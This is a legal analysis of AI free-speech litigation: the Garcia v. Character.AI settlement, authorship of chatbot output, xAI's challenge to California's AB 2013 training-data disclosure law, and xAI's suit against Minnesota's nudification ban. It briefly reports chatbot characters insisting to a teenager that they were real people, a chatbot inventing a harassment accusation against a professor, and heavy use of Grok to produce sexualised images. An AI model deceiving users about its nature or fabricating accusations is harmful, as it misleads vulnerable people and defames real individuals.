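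Conway's ruling on product liability may matter as much to developers as her remarks on speech. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned its defects and not the "ideas or expressions" within it. Goldman called this distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He cited an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, which rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protects expression that draws people in.

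The line is clearer for some features than for others. Whether an app checks ages does not depend on what its chatbots write, but Garcia's complaint that the characters insisted they were real people was about their words. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them online. That argument became much weaker five weeks after Conway's order, when the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check requirement for pornographic websites.

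Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. FIRE, a free-speech group that called Conway's analysis cursory, argued for an early appeal in its June *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Garcia instead agreed to settle with all the defendants. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* attributes this to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

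The companies also agreed to settle several suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). *Garcia* settled without a final ruling on whether the output was speech, and Conway's order does not bind other judges. Plaintiffs can still cite the order, and so can states that ban a kind of AI output outright, as Minnesota has done with nudified images.

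### Authorship and responsibility

A developer can strengthen its claim to be the speaker by training its model to follow stated values. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described training a model with a written "constitution", a set of instructions about how it should respond. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson cite that work as an example of people shaping a model's output to reflect their own views, and think such output may well convey those views. *Moody* gives them some support, because the majority relied on the platforms' written standards, and a published constitution is a similar document.

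Salib rejected this argument by comparing AI developers to parents. A mother may teach her child to be kind, and the child may then say that he loves Aunt Jennifer, whom his mother cannot stand. Although she shaped his values, his statement is not her speech. Salib doubted that better training methods would change this. He thought that even if a program exactly copied its user's brain, a court might still plausibly treat the program and the user as two speakers.

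The comparison to a parent understates a company's control over its model. A company can retrain the model overnight, test its answers in advance and block the ones it dislikes, which a parent cannot do with a child. The company also sells the answers. The comparison is more persuasive for answers that the company's stated values do not address. A developer that has instructed its model to take no side on abortion has a good claim that a neutral answer expresses the company's policy, but that instruction does not help a court decide whose speech a recipe is.

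Claiming authorship also makes it harder to avoid responsibility. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) recounts how a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited an invented news story. A company that claims such output as its own speech can hardly deny publishing the accusation. Volokh doubts that a general warning about errors would help, since a newspaper cannot avoid a libel suit by printing a notice that some of its stories may be wrong. AI companies also advertise their models as reliable, which makes it hard to argue that nobody should take the output as fact.

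Section 230 probably offers no protection either. It applies to information that somebody else provided, and Volokh points out that the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A developer that argues its training choices make the output its own speech would also have trouble arguing in another case that somebody else provided it.

But being the speaker also gives a company some protection against libel suits. A public official who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or acted recklessly, and a developer seldom knows about a single invented sentence. Volokh thinks that if the victim complains and the company then fails to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating the falsehood, a court might well find that the company acted knowingly. A company that denies being the speaker gives up part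 of this protection and makes it easier for a plaintiff to treat the chatbot as a defective product.

A document stating a company's values for its model could also become evidence against the company. If it says the model should discourage self-harm, a grieving parent can cite it to show that the company foresaw the danger, and then argue that a safer design was available. A company without such a document would have a weaker claim to authorship and would have to explain why it had taken no precautions.

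A company can avoid this choice by relying on its users' rights. As Goldman noted, a company that defends its users' right to receive replies need not say whether it publishes those replies, so it can still deny being the publisher in a defamation case. He was uneasy about using the argument in *Garcia*, where the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to what he was reading. The Sixth Circuit acted on a similar concern in 2026, when it refused to let NetChoice assert young users' rights in the Ohio case. The argument is likely to work better for a chatbot company challenging a law that restricts what adults may ask.

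## Laws that make companies disclose, and xAI's challenge to California, 2024 to 2026

Whether a chatbot's replies are speech matters much less when a state makes an AI company publish information about its products. People at the company have to write the disclosure, so it is plainly the company's speech. The dispute is over how strong a reason the state needs to require it.

Elon Musk's company xAI made that argument in a lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The suit challenged AB 2013, a law that requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. The law took effect three days later and has stayed in force since.

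### Why a true statement can be compelled speech

The Supreme Court treats the right to stay silent as part of the freedom of speech, and that right covers facts as well as opinions. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity. The Court reasoned that a law changes the content of people's speech when it makes them say something they would otherwise leave out.

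A literal reading of *Riley* would threaten every ingredient list and nutrition label. Courts avoid that result by treating most product information as commercial speech. *Zauderer* concerned lawyers who advertised that they charged a fee only if the client won. The Supreme Court let Ohio require them to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding facts.

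Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the xAI case, quotes the law professor Robert Post, who extends this reasoning. He argues that if the law protects commercial speech to keep accurate information moving, a rule that adds accurate information serves the First Amendment. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a dispute over drug prices, xAI counters that a business may value its right to stay silent as much as its right to speak, because rivals read disclosures too.

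A state defending a disclosure law therefore wants the court to classify the disclosure as commercial speech, and then to apply the *Zauderer* test rather than the more demanding *Central Hudson* test. If the court rejects that classification, the law usually faces strict scrutiny.

### Precedents for both sides

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to rely on. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, though xAI cites *NIFLA* as a case about strict scrutiny.

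Lower courts have read *NIFLA* differently. Companies cite it to argue that *Zauderer* does not apply to a disclosure if people disagree about its subject, and some judges have extended the ruling from abortion to scientific disputes over cancer. But the Supreme Court also allowed for traditional health and safety warnings in *NIFLA*, as xAI acknowledges in a footnote. In the 2019 case about phone radiation, the Ninth Circuit read *NIFLA* as a sign that *Zauderer* also applies to disclosures unrelated to preventing deception.

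*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a bigger threat to AI transparency laws because it concerned companies' reports on their own practices. Musk's X Corp. challenged California's AB 587, which required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. The trial judge accepted the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement.

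The judges suggested that a platform's terms of service and existing moderation policies could be commercial speech, and they did not object to transparency as such. But California had chosen the categories, so a company would have to say whether and how it moderated each one. The court thought those answers would reveal the company's opinions on controversial subjects. The court also applied strict scrutiny to the reports that California's design code required, as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out.

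The Ninth Circuit was much more receptive to a disclosure law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to explain their prices to a state agency, which publishes the explanations but withholds confidential trade secrets. The court acknowledged that these reports do not fit the usual definition of commercial speech, speech that does no more than propose a sale. It still treated them as commercial speech because they gave buyers information about products on the market, and the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

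*Stolfi* and *X Corp.* are difficult to reconcile, because a drug company's reasons for a price can be as politically sensitive as a platform's reasons for removing a post. The best distinction is that the Oregon law required companies to explain the prices of their own products, while AB 587 required platforms to give their views on other people's speech. AB 2013 is closer to the Oregon law, since training data goes into the developer's own product.

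### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets, covering at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the list, which includes:

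- who owns the datasets or where they came from;
- how they serve the system's intended purpose;
- how many data points they contain, for which a developer may give a range, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
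- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training rather than collected from the world.

The law applies to models released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national defence and available only to federal agencies.

Developers do not have to publish the datasets, their source code or a list of individual works. If an illustrator suspects that Grok was trained on her drawings, a summary might give her a source and a collection period to investigate, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It would not show whether a particular drawing was in the data.

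The statute does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute also has no enforcement section of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general law against unfair competition. By January 2026 the attorney general had issued no guidance, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and OpenAI's was especially general.

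xAI posted a limited disclosure of its own on 30 December, the day after it sued. The company maintained that this revealed no secrets, but it feared that California would demand more.

### The trade-secret claim

Most takings cases concern land, but xAI relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Pesticide makers had given data to the federal government, some of it under an explicit promise of confidentiality, and the Court held that revealing the data covered by that promise would be a taking.

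In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI first tried to show that it had trade secrets. A trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. As evidence of its efforts, xAI described confidentiality agreements, restricted storage and access that expires when a project ends. To show the value, it gave the example of a model trained on legal material. Most developers might collect court opinions from the courts' websites, while one finds a less obvious source or assembles a private set of briefs. A rival that learned of the source could get the same data.

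The company then argued that publication takes this property in either of the two ways that courts recognise. A *per se* taking occurs when the government appropriates property outright or destroys a basic part of ownership, such as the right to exclude others. xAI reasoned that this right is the only basic part of owning a secret, so making the owner publish the secret is like seizing it. A regulatory taking depends on a looser weighing of the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI said it had started building models in early 2023, nearly a year before legislators introduced AB 2013, and had relied on the state and federal laws that protect trade secrets.

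The *per se* argument faces an obstacle because the Ninth Circuit refused in *Stolfi* to apply that theory to trade secrets. The argument about expectations is stronger. The court ruled against the drug makers partly because their industry was so heavily regulated that they should have expected disclosure rules. California argued that xAI should also have expected closer regulation, even though generative AI was new. California's argument is less convincing against a company that chose its first datasets in 2023, and Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach could help the takings claim. xAI can also cite a 2002 ruling by another appeals court that tobacco companies could stop the disclosure of secret ingredients.

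But the Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays. xAI's case for an injunction therefore depends on its assertion that California offers no way to compensate it. The claim also fails if a summary as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, because xAI could then comply without revealing anything valuable. Sokhansanj expects xAI would have to show why its disclosure would harm it more than its competitors' disclosures had harmed them.

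### The speech and vagueness claims

xAI argued that AB 2013 compels speech about a particular subject and is therefore content-based. It relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, and asked for strict scrutiny.

xAI also argued that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It claimed that the exemptions for aircraft and defence systems favoured some ideas over others. This argument is weak, as Sokhansanj says, because an exemption based on a system's purpose does not take a side in any debate. xAI also pointed to a legislative report that described the law as a way to identify and reduce bias. It argued that if developers had to name their sources, California could press them to drop data the state considered biased and so change their models' output. Under *Moody*, a state may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of opinions, so this charge would be serious if xAI could show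 that California intended to do that.

xAI's more practical objection was that the disclosures would not help consumers. Most people choose a model by how well it works, so test results tell them more than the size of a dataset. xAI already publishes such results, including tests for political bias. It said that only competitors had the expertise to use the information in AB 2013's summaries.

This point has some merit, but not every consumer is an amateur. A hospital choosing a model for its staff may want to know whether the developer trained it on medical literature. Reporters and researchers can also read the summaries and explain them to everyone else.

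Finally, xAI called the law vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and the twelve topics are only a minimum. The law's main provision covers data used to "train" a model, but the next part refers to data used in its "development", which could include much more data. xAI wrote that it could not tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

The vagueness claim is in tension with the takings claim. xAI argues that nobody can tell what details AB 2013 requires, but to prove a taking it must show that the law requires details that would expose its secrets. A company may argue in the alternative, as xAI did, but California could avoid much of both problems by announcing that a short summary is enough.

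### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California heard the motion on 23 February 2026 and then asked the state for a further filing. In its response, xAI complained that California had not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement action (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*).

Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. xAI won only on standing. Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had complied in part and clearly did not want to disclose more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

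The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but rejected the takings claim because xAI had not identified its secrets. In its complaint, xAI described how AI companies in general obtain and clean data, and even admitted that many of them use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

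xAI had to describe its secrets in order to protect them, but it could ask Bernal for a protective order to keep the details confidential and then give him the specifics. Its own motion mentioned a similar order, which a judge had issued to keep information about training data confidential in a copyright case against OpenAI.

On the speech claim, Bernal first classified AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public rather than to report to a government agency. Under *Stolfi*, such a law normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because people can use them to compare models and decide whether to rely on them. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical or scientific data.

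Bernal did not accept that California was trying to change models' output. The law did not require developers to change their data, and the language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Some consumers might use the summaries to avoid models they suspected of political bias, but he thought they were entitled to.

Bernal then had to choose a test. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson* instead. (PPC Land calls *Zauderer* the stricter of the two, which is backwards.)

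This was the weakest step in his ruling. In the phone radiation case, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception, and trial judges in California have to follow that holding. California won anyway, but the choice left the state with a harder test to pass later.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also said that satisfying consumers' curiosity is not generally enough to justify a law, and that evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the twelve topics are excessive. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win.

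That phrase was a warning to California, but not a prediction that the state would lose. Bernal did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law required companies to disclose too much. xAI can fairly object that the state has the burden of justifying a restriction on speech, so gaps in the evidence should count against the state. Judges in several of the social media cases reasoned that way. But Bernal counted the gaps against xAI because it was asking for an order before trial.

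Bernal found the vagueness claim premature. He said the list of twelve topics made the phrase "high-level summary" reasonably clear, and a statute need not list every relevant factor. xAI had also used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. The company asked whether developers must describe systems they license from others, but it had not said that it licensed any. Bernal treated the whole challenge as an as-applied one, so he refused to decide problems that only other companies might have, although xAI's motion had also called the law vague on its face.

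### The appeal

xAI appealed within two weeks. Its opening brief of May 2026 called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

The company had already made its main objection in March, when it urged the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*. It argued that the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech has no limit, because almost any fact about a company might affect somebody's decision to buy. Shoppers would like to know, for example, how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or how much electricity a clothing brand uses. By that reasoning, the company argued, a state could demand internal memos about a product's flaws. Informing consumers would then both make the speech commercial and give the state the substantial interest that justifies the law under intermediate scrutiny.

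This is xAI's best argument, because if consumer interest is enough at both stages, the test can hardly ever protect a company. xAI quotes a similar warning that Brett Kavanaugh gave as an appeals judge in a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat. In the drug-price decision, the court said that curiosity alone is not enough, but xAI sees no real difference between curiosity and wanting information before buying something.

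California can partly answer with the requirement that a disclosure be no more extensive than necessary. Under that requirement, a judge could accept a general description of sources and reject a demand for internal strategy. But the limit matters only if courts enforce it, and Bernal postponed that question.

The two sides also disagreed about the precedents. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that its disclosures are not commercial because they do not propose a sale and the company has no economic reason to make them. The nonprofit replied that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either. xAI also tried to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to a government agency. The nonprofit answered that Oregon's agency publishes most of what it receives.

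On *X Corp.*, xAI pointed out that AB 2013 asks developers to explain how their data serves a system's "intended purpose" and why they cleaned it. Those are the two topics closest to an explanation of a company's views. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology responded that nobody argues about why developers clean data. That is mostly true when developers remove duplicates, but less obvious when they remove material they consider hateful or false, because explaining that decision could involve the same contested categories as California's content-moderation law. A court could deal with this by letting developers answer in general terms.

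California filed its brief in July and called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A week later, several groups filed briefs supporting the state. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, wants a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products and sees no sign of an undue burden on xAI, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Its support matters because free-speech groups often side with technology companies, as the ACLU did in Arkansas.

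Other supporters emphasised safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. If a developer keeps its data secret, outsiders cannot check whether it has done this. AB 2013 would help only a little. A developer might have to mention that it had filtered its data and why, but a high-level summary would not show whether the filter worked.

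The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The judges could rule for California by agreeing with Bernal that xAI offered too few facts, and say little about the First Amendment. They could also adopt *Zauderer*, which would make later disclosure laws much easier to defend.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the opposite danger, that if the court applied strict scrutiny, companies could use its reasoning against many other disclosure rules, including the safety reports that California's SB 53 requires. The headline goes too far, because a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which have their own transparency laws. As the article acknowledges, a ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would also do less damage elsewhere. A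 lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California.

### California's climate reports

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two other disclosure laws. SB 253 requires large companies that do business in California to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including direct emissions, such as exhaust from their own vehicles, and indirect ones, such as those of their suppliers. SB 261 requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. In October 2025, regulators identified more than 4,000 companies that the two laws might cover, according to Ballotpedia's *Ninth Circuit halts California climate-disclosure rule*.

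The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that both laws compel speech on controversial policy. A trial judge refused to block either one. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit granted an injunction pending appeal against SB 261 alone (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). The first reports on financial risk were due six weeks later.

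On 9 November 2026 the court let the requirement to report direct emissions stand but found that the requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risk were likely invalid. The three duties differ in how much judgment they require. A company can calculate its direct emissions from the fuel it burns. It often has to estimate its suppliers' emissions, and to report financial risk it has to predict how a changing climate will affect its business.

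Most of AB 2013's topics resemble direct emissions on this scale, because a developer knows whether it licensed a dataset and when it collected the data. The topics about purpose are more vulnerable to legal challenge, but they require a developer to explain its past decisions rather than forecast harm. Reports about what a model might do in the future would be more vulnerable still.

### Warning labels on social media

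When a law requires a warning label, the state usually decides what the company has to say. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's law requiring warning labels on social media. Lawsuits are also challenging such laws in Minnesota and New York, and NetChoice brought the New York case.

Laws that require social media warnings are harder to defend than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are informally separating disclosures that explain how a product works from those that imply it is harmful. Social media warnings imply harm, and the companies dispute the science behind them. A state could reduce the legal risk by requiring apps to show a fact that nobody disputes, such as how long a user has been on the app that day.

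Under AB 2013, by contrast, the developer writes its own summary and can add an explanation if it thinks a figure might mislead readers.

The table compares AB 2013 with earlier disclosure rules that courts have tested.

| Rule | What it compels | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's notice for pregnancy centres (*NIFLA*) | A state-written notice about free or low-cost abortions | Failed even intermediate scrutiny | Likely invalid |
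| Berkeley's phone notice | A warning about radiation from phones carried in a pocket | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| California's AB 587 (*X Corp.*) | Reports on how platforms handle hate speech, misinformation and similar topics | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| California's design code | Reports on children's exposure to harmful content | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Oregon's drug-price law (*Stolfi*) | Drug makers' explanations of their prices | *Central Hudson* | Upheld |
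| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training data | *Central Hudson* | In force; appeal undecided on 28 November 2026 |

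## xAI, the Justice Department and limits on what AI may produce, 2026

xAI's California lawsuit concerns what a developer must publish about its models. Its lawsuit in Minnesota concerns what a model may produce. On 27 July 2026 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, to block a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a realistic sexual image. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* is the first full test of a free-speech claim against a limit on an AI tool's output. Two courts have issued orders in the case, but neither has decided whether the ban is constitutional.

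### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew had used AI to make sexual images of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. Legislators also heard about a study estimating that users of Grok's image-editing feature had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

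The Minnesota House passed the AI nudification ban by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate passed it by 65 to 0, according to *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software to let people use it to nudify an image or video. Material counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part is that person's own. The law does not apply to software such as Photoshop when a human creator has to apply substantial skill and judgment.

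The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. People depicted in the images can also sue for damages.

Most earlier laws on sexual deepfakes punish the people who make the images, not the companies that make the tools (Fortune, 2026). The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. Minnesota's law instead imposes strict liability on the toolmaker, so the company's knowledge and intent do not matter. xAI forbids users to nudify people without their consent and has sued some who allegedly evaded its filters, but it could still owe a penalty whenever a user succeeds.

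### Why xAI calls the ban too broad

xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading fake nude images of others. Its main claim is overbreadth, that the law also forbids too many images the First Amendment protects. The state answered on 14 August in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

One dispute is over pictures without nudity. The statute uses the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI's examples include a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replied that the harm lies in exposing a part of the body that the person had chosen to cover. On this reasoning, Grok harms a clothed man by putting him in a Speedo, even though a swimmer might choose to pose in one.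 The argument is coherent, but by making it the state concedes that the ban covers pictures no more revealing than what people wear at the beach.

The state also argued that the realism requirement exempts all parody, as courts had held about Minnesota's election-deepfake law. But the nudification law's test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene took place. A realistic picture of a politician as a strongman could be obvious satire and still show what appears to be the politician's own chest.

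The state also answered that a satirist could make the same picture in Photoshop, and that people could more easily recognise that version as fake. This option is less useful to someone who lacks Photoshop skills, and a skilled editor might produce an equally realistic image.

The law has no exception for consent either. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court on 19 August, according to Gizmodo. Minnesota replied that an adult who wants a nude photo can take one. It compared the ban to the federal law against breaking DVD encryption. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2024, partly because a teacher who wanted to show a film clip in class could use an ordinary DVD player.

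A couple exchanging photos can use a camera, but a surgeon can't use one to show a patient how she might look after a breast reconstruction. An exception for consent would resolve both cases with little harm to the law's purpose, though a company would then need a way to check that the consent was real.

### Liability without knowledge

The Supreme Court limited strict liability for speech in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the owner did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful ones.

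xAI makes a similar argument about AI companies. A developer that faces a $500,000 penalty for each mistake has good reason to block many lawful pictures too. xAI told the trial court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* warns that, if other states pass their own rules, Grok could offer different features in each state.

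Minnesota can distinguish *Smith*. Its law imposes civil penalties rather than criminal ones, and xAI built the tool, whereas a bookseller does not write the books. xAI can test Grok Imagine, its image generator, and has said it can switch off the relevant feature. The state also cited xAI's own abuse figures as evidence that the company knows how to identify illegal use. But xAI may not be able to prevent every violation even if it can detect many, so a duty to take reasonable precautions would be easier to defend than liability for any image that gets through.

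*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) says the appeal may settle what state of mind a government must prove to hold an AI company liable. That would matter well beyond nudification, because legislators could write a strict-liability rule for almost any harmful output.

### How many images are protected

Even if the ban covers some protected images, *Moody* requires xAI to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The figures in xAI's complaint help the state more than the company. xAI said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. It gave no comparable figures for lawful images. It mentioned colouring pages and restored family photographs, but nobody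 disputes that the ban allows these.

These figures do not settle the matter because neither side had counted the protected and unprotected images that the ban covers, which is the relevant comparison. Minnesota is right that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity. It also called nonconsensual sexual images of adults unprotected, citing a 2020 decision of the Minnesota Supreme Court. That overstates the decision, which upheld the state's revenge-porn law because the law passed strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The decision still helps Minnesota because it shows that a carefully written law on such images can pass that test.

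xAI argued that existing laws were a less restrictive alternative. Minnesota responded that relying on them was like setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. A removal request works only after somebody has found the image, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. The state has a better answer here than Virginia had in defending its one-hour limit on social media, because it can point to widespread abuse that continued while the alternatives were in force.

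### A tool or a speaker

Minnesota argued more broadly that providing Grok Imagine is not speech, so none of these questions should matter. xAI itself calls the program a tool and describes its output as images "that users create". The state cited the Third Circuit's ruling on gun-printing files, the Second Circuit's DVD ruling and Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*.

Those cases help the state less than they appear to, because the Second Circuit treated the DVD program as speech and Judge Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech. A program that unlocks a disc also differs from one that produces a picture, since people look at the picture for what it shows. And although a camera is a tool too, several appeals courts protect people who use one to film the police.

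Minnesota argued that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights either, because the company forbids nudification and has sued users over it. But the overbreadth claim mainly concerns satirists and consenting adults, and a policy against nonconsensual images does not put xAI in conflict with them, though its interests do conflict with those of users who abuse other people's photos. The objection was stronger in the Ohio case, where the platforms might profit from the habits the law was meant to prevent.

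Finally, the state argued that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates what a program can do, regardless of the message a picture conveys. This is hard to accept, because officials must look at what the picture depicts to tell whether a tool has broken the law. Minnesota cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision on billboards, which held that a rule can be content-neutral even if officials have to read a sign to apply it. But the billboard rule depended on the sign's location, not its subject. A court that treats the images as speech will probably apply strict scrutiny, and the missing exceptions would then be a serious problem for the state.

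### The district court's rulings on delay

Judge Donovan Frank has not ruled on any of these arguments. xAI requested emergency relief on 29 July, two days after suing and three days before the law took effect. Frank told the two sides to try to agree on a temporary arrangement, but they could not. He refused the request on 31 July, explaining in his *Order* (2026) that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate.

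Challenges to another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets due to take effect on 1 August, gave the state a good example of how the company could have proceeded. Opponents of the ban filed three suits between 19 May and 3 June, which left time for full arguments and a ruling on 27 July.

Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that xAI would have sued sooner "if xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm", and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes his view that Minnesota had targeted the tools as a direct response to a new kind of harm. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

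The law allowed Frank to stop there. In another 2026 case, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely speech violation. But Frank's reasoning about delay was open to challenge. He relied on the election-deepfake case, in which Mary Franson had waited 16 months. The Eighth Circuit said her wait undercut the usual "sense of urgency", as Bloomberg Law reported. xAI waited less than three months and sued before the statute took effect, and a judge in Virginia had excused a wait twice as long as xAI's.

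The balance of harms is also hard to judge without considering the speech claim. If the ban is valid, every week without it exposes more people to abuse, but if it is far too broad, Minnesota has no legitimate interest in preventing some of the expression it covers, because that expression is lawful.

### The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order

xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. Frank then refused an injunction pending appeal for the same reasons as before, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit granted one on 2 October, when the law had been in force for two months.

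The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty's *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban* (2026). xAI had disputed Frank's finding of delay and pointed to Grok's "rigorous protections", according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have accepted xAI's argument about delay, seen merit in its speech claim, or both. Courts normally consider an appellant's chance of success before granting such an order, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But like the Supreme Court's unexplained order in favour of Mississippi, it gives other courts little guidance.

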